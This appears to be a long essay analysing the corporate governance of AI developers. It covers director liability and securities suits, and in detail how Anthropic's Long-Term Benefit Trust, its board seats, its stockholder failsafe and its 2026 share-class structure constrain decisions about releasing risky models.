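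In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Two years later the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to seek compensation separately.

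An AI developer's board that had no process for hearing about catastrophic risk would closely resemble Blue Bell's. But food and aircraft makers, unlike AI developers, work under detailed safety regulations, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business risks. A claim against an AI developer's directors becomes stronger as governments pass AI safety laws, such as California's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, because the board has to monitor compliance with them.

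A PBC's directors would probably also argue that a *Caremark* claim about public safety is really a balancing claim, so the minimum stake requirement and the protections of section 365(c) should apply. That argument seems weak if the board ignored a specific law, but stronger if it ignored a danger that no law covered.

A *Caremark* claim is for neglect, so it would not help against Company A's board, which studied the danger for two months and accepted it. Such claims also usually come after a disaster, when the company has losses to recover. If those losses bankrupted the company, its claims against directors would become assets for its creditors, including injured people. A recovery as large as Boeing's would then cover about 0.0002% of $100 trillion in harm.

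### Suing over what the company said

Federal securities law lets investors with a stake of any size sue to recover losses caused by false or misleading statements about matters important to an investment. A developer that falsely claimed to have run a particular safety test could face such a suit if the truth came out and its shares fell. Courts usually dismiss suits over vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously".

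Risk warnings make these suits harder to win. Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of them, including one about "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. After a disaster, investors could hardly claim that they had not been warned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. An investor might call playing down the danger misleading. But if Mowshowitz is right that the filing also plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety, that would help Anthropic in court, because modest promises give investors less to sue over.

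Securities law deters companies from misleading investors more than from taking risks. If Company A told investors that it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and then did so, it would not have misled them. If it had misled them, any compensation would go to investors for the fall in the value of their shares.

Some companies are trying to keep these claims out of court. In September 2025 the SEC removed its restrictions on clauses that send investors' securities claims to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that Delaware companies may adopt these clauses, and that the clauses would spare companies from paying to settle weak class actions. A reply on the same site, *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory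 Arbitration Clauses”* (2026), cites the legislature's synopsis of a 2025 amendment. According to the synopsis, a company may choose arbitration only if shareholders can still bring their claims in a Delaware court. The reply's argument is stronger if judges give the synopsis much weight, but they could decide that the wording of the statute matters more.

Texas offers companies another way to limit these suits. SpaceX's Texas bylaws stop shareholders from suing as a class, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Most investors lose too little to justify hiring their own lawyer, so without class actions many valid claims would never reach a judge or an arbitrator.

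### No public enforcer

Delaware's PBC subchapter gives the state's attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing requirement. Attorneys general do supervise the use of charitable assets, which gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California leverage over OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers. But revoking the charter would end the whole company, so this power is badly suited to correcting one decision about one model. Officials can also enforce consumer protection and other ordinary laws against a PBC, as they can against any business.

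### Would stronger enforcement make boards safer?

Weak enforcement is largely deliberate. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe the minimum stake as a way to reserve these suits for shareholders with an appreciable holding. They consider the protection from liability an enormous advantage for companies that want to do good while making a profit.

People who worry about AI also have a reason to like this arrangement, because stricter review could produce more suits against cautious boards than reckless ones. A court that examined Company A's decision closely would presumably examine Company B's just as closely, and investors who have missed out on $18.5 billion have more money and motive to sue than people who fear a catastrophe. The listing makes the arrangement's protection of cautious boards more valuable, because thousands of investors could now afford the minimum stake.

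This is a good argument for protecting Company B, but it does not show that Company A deserves the same protection. Delaware could defer to boards that give up profit for public safety and look harder at boards that do the opposite. This rule would be hard to apply, since Company A would say that its release also served the public by speeding up medical research, and judges would have to assess probabilities that AI experts disagree about. Still, courts assess disputed expert evidence in other cases, and they could start with boards that had not seriously tried to estimate the risk.

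The argument also does not explain why only shareholders may sue. Investors who dislike Company B's caution can sell their stock or, if they have enough votes, replace the directors. People endangered by Company A who own no shares in it can do neither.

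## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work?

Since 2023, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no money invested in the company, has had the power to replace some of its directors. Anthropic wrote that the Trust was, in effect, "a different kind of stockholder".

### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, in which the trustees pursue a stated goal and nobody is entitled to the property. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people. For example, a parent might leave money in trust for their children, who can go to court if the trustees waste it.

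Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust's purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances the same three interests its directors must balance. This is weaker than an instruction to put safety first. A trustee who ignored stockholders, or considered only them, would be departing from the Trust's purpose.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the company's first investment documents, in 2021. They provided for the committee to elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic used the two years in between to redesign the arrangement, with outside lawyers looking for weaknesses in it.

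The Trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust company also serves as "Administrative Trustee", with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law. The voting trustees own no Anthropic stock and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new members themselves. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that the trustees decide by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee.

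That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do a nominating committee's work, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust elects most of its board. The Trust's own power therefore allows a senior manager to sit on the committee, which hears about new trustees in advance and can comment on candidates, though the trustees make the choice.

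The one-year terms are supposed to keep trustees accountable to their peers. But a trustee who disagrees with the other four can lose their seat within a year, which could discourage the stubbornness that a mission guardian may need.

### From one director of five to four of seven

The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created when it closed its Series C, a private fundraising round, in 2023. At first the stock entitled the Trust to elect one of the company's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised certain amounts of money, giving the Trust a majority within four years. The Series C investors also gained a director of their own.

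Anthropic introduced the Trust gradually because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting. The company also believed that a young business works best without too many people to satisfy, while a mature one affects outsiders more and needs more checks.

The board has since grown to seven seats. According to Zinner, the Trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026. One of the four requires an additional approval. Shareholders fill the other three seats by general vote, and the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of those votes.

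The Trust holds one Class T share. It held 1,000 until Anthropic merged them into one in September 2026. This did not change the Trust's power, because the charter gives the right to elect directors to the class as a whole. For the same reason, the Trust does not need to buy more stock as the company grows, and selling shares to the public does not dilute its power.

### What the trustees can do

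The trustees' main power is to elect and remove the Class T directors. They are also entitled to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Releasing a model may not count as transferring it, since customers usually use Anthropic's models on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. The trustees may therefore have no right to formal warning before an ordinary release.

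A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. This right could matter a great deal, because a trustee who cannot find out what a model did in testing has little basis for judging the directors who approved it. However, the trustees have to know what to ask for, and the company can refuse requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or when the expense would be clearly unreasonable.

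The trustees also advise Anthropic's board and management on AI's benefits and risks. Anthropic described this role, along with choosing directors, when it announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, to the Trust. Management can ignore the advice, though it might hesitate to ignore people who choose most of the company's board.

The trustees also have a small public platform. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. A trustee could use those pages to disagree with the company's account of its progress. But the company publishes the report, and trustees with a serious complaint would probably take it to the board first.

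### What happens if the trustees disagree with the board?

The directors the Trust elects have the same legal duties as the other directors, and they cannot simply take orders from the trustees. A director who voted against a release only because a trustee said so would have trouble showing that the decision was informed, and could lose the safe harbor's protection.

Suppose the hypothetical $20 billion release comes before a full board. If the Trust's four directors think the risk to the public is too great, they can outvote the other three. If the four want to release the model but the trustees think this is reckless, the trustees cannot reverse the decision. They can argue with the directors and, if that fails, remove them and elect others.

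Removing directors would be a clumsy remedy when time is short. Until new directors arrived, the board would have only the three directors the Trust did not elect, possibly too few to hold a valid vote, while the company's managers continued preparations. The new directors would need time to study the model and might reach the same conclusion as their predecessors. The threat of removal is credible only if the trustees have suitable replacements ready.

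The Trust is better suited to influencing the company gradually. Directors who know that the trustees will ask about catastrophic risk before the next election have a reason to raise it with management now. Trustees can also choose directors who would raise it without that pressure.

### Can the Trust block company decisions?

On October 22, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trust could fill the board and block important decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carries the report in German. If the Trust had such a veto, the trustees could stop a dangerous release themselves, which would be a far stronger check than a right to elect directors.

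The registration statement that Anthropic filed four days later does not support this. In it, Anthropic wrote that the stock has no vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally, apart from electing and removing the Class T directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company also expressly denied the trustees any authority over daily management or setting strategy.

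The Journal's claim is true in a looser sense, since four directors can block anything that needs the board's approval. Loops similarly guesses that the notice rights exist so that the Trust can act through its directors to prevent something it dislikes. Before the listing, the charter also required the Trust's consent to convert its Class T stock into ordinary shares. That was a real veto, but it protected the Trust's own position and gave it no say over the business.

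Anthropic may have added to the confusion by saying in 2023 that Class T stock came with "protective provisions". Investors in private companies normally use that phrase for a right to veto certain decisions, but the provisions Anthropic described only required the company to notify the Trust.

### Who can take the trustees to court?

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so someone else must have the right to sue them. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. They do not specify the percentage or the length of time.

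*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, quotes this clause as one reason to doubt that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The clause is less worrying than it may look, because without some enforcer, trustees could neglect their duties for years without the matter reaching a court. The power to enforce the agreement is also separate from the power to change it, which some stockholders had through the failsafe.

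The list of parties who can enforce the Trust leaves out anyone likely to sue trustees for doing too little. If the trustees become friendly with management and stop asking difficult questions, Anthropic's managers are unlikely to complain, and large stockholders would lose little in the short run. If the trustees instead fill the board with people who hold back a lucrative model, both the company and its investors have a motive to sue. They could argue that the trustees had neglected the part of the Trust's purpose that concerns stockholders. Such a suit might well fail, because the purpose leaves so much to judgment, but trustees who do too much face almost all of the threat.

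Anthropic could have reduced this imbalance by also giving an outside party, such as a safety research institute or a public official, the right to enforce the agreement.

### Which documents were secret?

For three years, outsiders had to piece most of this together from short descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers. Anyone could get the company's charter from the state of Delaware, but it covers only the Class T stock. The trust agreement, which governs the trustees, stayed private, and the Trust didn't have to file anything publicly.

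In early October 2026, loops was still guessing at parts of the structure. The charter mentioned a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had apparently joined. loops thought this agreement might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, which would matter to anyone assessing the trustees' independence.

The listing made much more of this public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed on October 26. They include five charter and bylaw documents, the investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Rijo's inventory has no item called a voting agreement. Such agreements among a private company's owners usually end when the company goes public, so the missing one may no longer matter, but it could have shaped the appointments the Trust made before then.

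Securities law led to this disclosure, which the Trust's own rules did not require. If Anthropic had stayed private, the people the Trust is supposed to protect might still be unable to read its terms.

### Directors elected late and a seat left empty

The Trust could elect a director from 2023 but first did so in May 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined the board in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that the Trust must have done so. On April 14 the Trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

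That gave the Trust four of the seven directors, about a year before the four-year limit. The majority ended less than seven weeks later, when Kreps resigned in May. The reason was presumably a conflict of interest, according to loops. The seat was still empty on October 7.

During those months the board had six members. The Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, while stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei would have decided an evenly split vote on a dangerous release.

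No public account describes such a tie, and directors do not always vote with the people who elected them. The gap is still hard to excuse, because electing directors is the Trust's main job and the company was preparing for one of the largest stock market listings in history. The best explanation is probably a shortage of suitable candidates. A director needs experience running a large organization and no serious conflict of interest with Anthropic, which by 2026 was selling to, buying from or competing with much of the technology industry.

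The trustees' own seats have also stood empty for long periods.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | in office October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | before October 2026 |
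| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | before October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | in office October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | in office October 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | in office October 2026 |

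For more than a year after Christiano left, only three of the five seats were filled. One seat was vacant again when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026.

Matheny left the trust to avoid conflicts with RAND's research on AI policy, and Christiano left to take a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Cuéllar's departure is more awkward because, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, he left after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

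There is no sign that the prospect of this job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But a rule against owning stock cannot make trustees fully independent if they can move straight into a senior position at the company they oversee. A trustee who hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with management. A waiting period of a year or two would deal with most of this problem, but would make some candidates harder to recruit.

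### Do the trustees need to be experts in AI safety?

Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, and had helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Matheny had worked on AI policy and national security. The other three came from charities, two of them in global health, so the original group was less specialized in AI safety than its reputation might suggest. Later appointments have left the Trust with even less expertise in the field.

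Anthropic has presented its appointments to the Trust as a deliberate widening of the Trust's expertise. When announcing Fontaine's appointment, it argued that AI will affect global health, international security and democratic institutions, and that the Trust's membership should reflect this. Anthropic (2026) cited Cuéllar's experience in law, governance and international affairs. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said the appointment would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense.

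Some of these choices fit the Trust's purpose better than they may seem to. Bernanke's academic work was on the role of banks in financial crises, and Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the Trust gave the risks that banks create for the wider financial system as an example of a harmful externality. One of the explanation's two examples of the Trust's work was making sure that models are secure enough to resist a hostile state, a subject on which Fontaine should be useful.

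The appointments have not satisfied everyone. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) called Bernanke a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question. Mowshowitz wrote after the October filing that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic's registration statement strengthens this criticism. It says the Trust is intended to consist of people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, nearly the same words Anthropic used in 2023. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, a security expert, an economist and a physicist, none of whom had made a career in AI safety.

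Trustees arguably do not need to be AI experts, because they choose directors and do not evaluate models. Similarly, a hospital's trustees do not need to be surgeons, as long as they can recognize a competent director and notice when the board is failing. People who have run large institutions may be better at this than researchers, and less easily impressed by a confident chief executive.

This is a reasonable defense of the trustees, but it makes the choice of directors more important, and the Trust has not elected an AI safety researcher to the board either. The four directors it has chosen so far come from software, entertainment, government and medicine. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has at least run a company that must show regulators its products are safe before it can sell them, which is more relevant than anything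 in the other three careers. But both committee members will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to judge how dangerous a new model is, and on outside experts if they ask for any.

The reply also covers only half of the trustees' job. Kahn reports that they advise the company on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. Someone who understands a test can give much better advice on whether it has ruled out a dangerous ability. The trustees can use their right to request resources to get expert help, but an occasional adviser is no substitute for a colleague who can tell them that management's answer makes no sense.

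The trustees could fill the vacant fifth seat with someone who has expertise in AI safety. Finding a candidate may be difficult, because many leading safety researchers work for Anthropic or its competitors, own stock in them, or have moved to government institutes that test their models. The trustees could consider university researchers and retired specialists, or ask a researcher who owns Anthropic stock to sell it before joining.

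## Who can overrule Anthropic's Trust, and what did the 2026 listing change?

Before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. The listing left outside investors with almost no chance of doing this on their own. It also gave seven of the co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote and let a board committee and the company's employees contest one of the Trust's four directors.

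### The failsafe

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described "failsafe" provisions under which large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers. Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make a major change, of which only this one bypassed the trustees. The trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. That time limit was presumably meant to stop the trustees from rewriting their own terms with directors they had picked.

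Anthropic defended the power to overrule the Trust by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Trustees might prove incompetent, quarrel for years or pursue a cause that has little to do with AI. Without a way to overrule them, five people whom no outsider elects could choose the board of one of the world's most valuable companies indefinitely. Anthropic also wanted the Trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, so it designed the required majority to rise as the Trust's power grew.

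This is a good argument for having a way to overrule the trustees, but a weaker one for giving that power to stockholders, who did not have to show that the trustees had done anything wrong. Anthropic could have required a court or an independent panel to find that the trustees had failed. Morley and colleagues wrote openly that the failsafe "safeguards the interests of stockholders", but trustees might have to act against those interests in an emergency.

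### What the charter required

Neither description gave figures. In 2024 a blogger who had already argued that the Trust might be powerless obtained the charter from Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could reach the required majority in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust first became entitled to elect a majority of the board.

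| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vote | 75% of all voting power | 85% of all voting power |
| Three separate votes, all required | a majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

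Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, and Series A was an early round of it. Neither the Trust's own Class T stock nor preferred stock without general voting rights counted toward these votes.

The second route, an alliance of founders and investors, was the easier way to overrule the Trust because it could require far fewer votes than the first. Suppose, hypothetically, that the founders held 15% of the votes, the Series A investors 15%, later investors 50%, and employees and others the remaining 20%. Under the later thresholds, the founders, Series A investors and later investors would need to supply 11.25%, 7.5% and 37.5% of all votes respectively, or about 56% in total. This route required the founders' agreement but not the employees'.

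Changing the relevant parts of the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. The board then had five members, so four had to approve, including at least two of the three whom the Trust could elect. This protection depended on the Trust filling its seats. When it became entitled to elect three directors in November 2024, it had elected only one.

A trust agreement separate from the charter governs the trustees. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. loops concluded that any power to end the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement. The 2024 blogger had noticed similar wording that seemed to prevent Anthropic from disempowering the Trust as long as the Trust's stock existed, but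 wrote that this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside.

Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter and the trust agreement used the same amendment rules, including the one that bypassed the trustees, which is hard to reconcile with loops's conclusion. Morley's group helped draft the documents, and neither blogger was a lawyer, but Anthropic had amended the charter since the group wrote.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because stockholders who could rewrite the trust agreement would not need to amend the charter. They could replace the trustees or change their instructions, and whoever then controlled the Class T stock would still elect most of the board. It is not clear that the charter's requirement of 75% of the board would have stopped them.

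### How serious was the threat?

The blogger originally complained that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds and who held the voting shares. If a few large investors held most of the votes, they might easily be able to get rid of an inconvenient Trust.

Stockholders might never have to overrule the Trust. In the hypothetical release from earlier sections, the expected gain to stockholders is $18.5 billion and the expected loss to society is $80 billion. If the Trust's directors blocked that release, stockholders with 85% of the votes could end the Trust and elect new directors who would release the model. Trustees who foresaw this might choose directors who would never provoke stockholders to do so. The Trust's powers would then remain intact, and outsiders couldn't tell that the failsafe had influenced every appointment.

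But 85% is a demanding threshold, since any group with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block the combined vote. The founders could block the other route. After trying to work out who held how much stock, the blogger tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable" but still asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

The Trust could probably have defied Anthropic's investors for as long as the founders supported it, so "powerless" was too strong. Its position would have been much weaker if the founders and investors had both opposed it, which could easily happen in a dispute over a profitable model that the founders had built and believed in.

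### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's founders had no special voting power before the listing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report from August 2026, noted that they owned little of the company compared with founders of other technology firms. By September the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for seven of its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

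In its October 26 filing, Anthropic calls the result "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Class A is the stock the public can buy on Nasdaq, under the symbol ANT.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and others | one per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | yes |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters only | none |
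| F | the Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
| N | mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires one | same as Class A |
| T | the Trust (one share) | elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold most of the board seats | none |

The general vote covers most matters that go to shareholders, including mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Popular AI warns against adding the Trust's power to the founders' 50.1%, because the two apply to different decisions. Together, though, the Trust and the founders can elect the whole board, and public investors normally do not elect any directors.

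The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves out Ben Mann, whom Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call a co-founder.

The members' votes are far out of proportion to their investment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and that together they own about a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80% of that stock, and can give away up to 98% without losing their say over the Class F share. If they all gave away 98%, they would control 50.1% of the general vote with about 0.2% of the company. Issuing more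 stock does not dilute the Class F vote.

This arrangement lets founders give away most of their wealth without losing control, and people with less money at stake may find it easier to turn down profitable but dangerous opportunities. But it also removes one of the usual reasons for trusting a controlling shareholder, which is that bad decisions will cost that person a lot of money.

Founder control is common at technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns may reassure Anthropic's investors, but they don't show whether founders look after the public. Few other founders share control with a body like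 the Trust.

### When the founders disagree or leave

The Class F share votes as one bloc if most of the founders in the LLC agree. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal to publish more safety tests, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favor, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the proposal passes. Investors who normally have no influence would then decide the outcome, so they have a reason to watch for disagreements among the founders.

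Class F ends if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings.

The founders may also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site TechCrunch. Investors sometimes ask for a "sunset", a date on which founders' extra votes disappear automatically. Anthropic's provision is much weaker than a sunset because the founders can decide to keep control.

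Once Class F is gone, the Trust still elects most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. Shareholders gain control of the other seats, but KSL reports that the board will then be split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. With seven seats, only two or three would come up for election each year. Companies adopted staggered boards like this to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority. Most large US companies have since abandoned them under pressure from investors.

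While the Trust exists, a staggered board adds only a little protection, because a hostile buyer could not win the Trust's seats. It would matter much more if the Trust disappeared and shareholders elected every director. Anthropic has planned for that possibility. Even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though earlier sections showed that these leave directors a great deal of freedom.

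### A director the founders do not want

Suppose the trustees decide that the board has become too relaxed about catastrophic risk. They choose a safety researcher who has publicly opposed the hypothetical $20 billion release, and all seven founders object. The founders' options depend on which board seat the trustees are filling.

The founders decide who fills the three board seats that ordinary shareholders elect, because they hold 50.1% of the vote. The Trust has no vote on those seats.

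The Trust has four seats, and its choice is final in three of them. The trustees elect the researcher by a vote among themselves. The founders' majority does not apply, and neither the board nor the employees can reverse the appointment. The Trust can remove directors from these seats in the same way.

The fourth is a "designated" seat with different rules, according to 凤凰网:

1. The Trust nominates the researcher.
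2. The board's nominating committee can approve the choice, and the researcher joins the board.
3. If the committee refuses, the decision goes to Anthropic's employees, who vote on it.
4. If the employees back the Trust, the researcher joins despite the committee's objection. If they reject the researcher, the Trust presumably has to find someone else.

The same procedure applies if the Trust wants to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. If the trustees do allege misconduct, the committee cannot send the removal to the employees.

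These details come from accounts of the October filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had filed an amended version with new text on AI safety by early November. In Zinner's account of the final prospectus, one of the Trust's four seats still needs an additional approval, so the basic arrangement seems to have survived.

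The contested seat gives the Trust its majority on the seven-seat board. If the Trust chooses only three directors, they can be outvoted by the founders' three and a designated director who usually agrees with management. If the dispute leaves the seat empty, the board has three directors from each side. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei would have broken a tie as chief executive.

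The committee is also less independent than at most listed companies, because Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on it under Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies. She therefore has a say in whether to challenge the Trust's choice, though the other members may disagree with her.

The founders' power over the designated seat has limits. They cannot propose removing a director, because only the Trust can do that. They also cannot keep a particular person off the board, because the trustees could put that person in one of their other three seats, moving someone out if necessary, and nominate a less controversial candidate for the designated one. The committee and the employees together can require that one of the four directors be acceptable to at least one of the two groups, but they cannot choose that director.

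### How would employees vote?

Only employees hold Class E stock, and the co-founders are excluded from it, so the vote is more than a formality. Anthropic's staff know far more about its models than the public does, and many joined because they worry about AI. They might well prefer a safety researcher to a candidate suggested by management.

Employees also depend on management for their jobs and promotions, and those who own Anthropic stock would lose money if caution lowered its price. An employee with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000 if the price fell by 10%. In a dispute between well-known founders and four trustees whom most employees have probably never met, many would be inclined to support the founders.

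OpenAI's employees helped force the return of Sam Altman after the board dismissed him as chief executive in 2023, and 凤凰网's account suggests that Anthropic has turned this kind of employee power into a formal vote. Unlike an improvised revolt, the vote concerns one seat, so employees who side with management do not have to threaten to resign or bring down the whole board. But employees cannot start a vote themselves, so if the Trust and the nominating committee agree on a timid director, those who want a tougher one have no say.

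### Did the failsafe survive?

A version of shareholders' power to overrule the Trust survived the 2026 listing. 凤凰网 reports that once the founders' control has ended, the Trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw with the board's approval. The old charter also used the 85% figure. The route through three separate votes could hardly have continued in its old form, because it depended on separate classes of preferred stock and all five classes in the listing are common stock.

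The same 85% is much harder to reach at a listed company. Before the listing, Anthropic had a limited number of investors and could contact them directly. Now thousands of people and funds own its shares, and small shareholders often do not vote. If the 85% is a share of all outstanding stock, as it was in the old charter, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the Trust.

While Class F exists, outside investors would find it even harder to end the Trust if the founders objected. If the vote includes the Class F share, other shareholders cannot get more than 49.9% of the vote without the founders. If it includes only Class A, the founders' holdings would come close to the 15% needed to block the proposal, judging by the reported stakes of the largest Class N holders. That second obstacle will shrink as the founders give their shares away.

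The Trust can also give up its power if the board approves, and the Trust elects most of the board. Trustees who grew close to management, or who came to believe that the Trust was no longer useful, might therefore end it without asking shareholders. While Class F existed, the founders would presumably then elect all seven directors. The designated seat does not prevent the Trust from giving up its power, because the three directors it chooses freely and the three chosen by the founders would be more than enough to approve the decision.

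The Trust's terms can also be changed without removing the Trust. Under the rules that Morley and colleagues described, once the Trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could no longer make major changes without the stockholders. A change then needed approval from either the stockholders and trustees together or a supermajority of stockholders. If those rules still apply and an ordinary majority of the general vote is enough when the trustees agree, the founders can now give the stockholders' consent on their own.

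### Who gained from the listing?

Outside investors got the least say over the company. Anthropic warned them in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. KSL's report describes the structure as insulation that lets the company pursue what it considers best for humanity. Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the founders refused the hypothetical release, shareholders who wanted the $18.5 billion could not vote them out. An ordinary listed company with the same owners would not have this protection.

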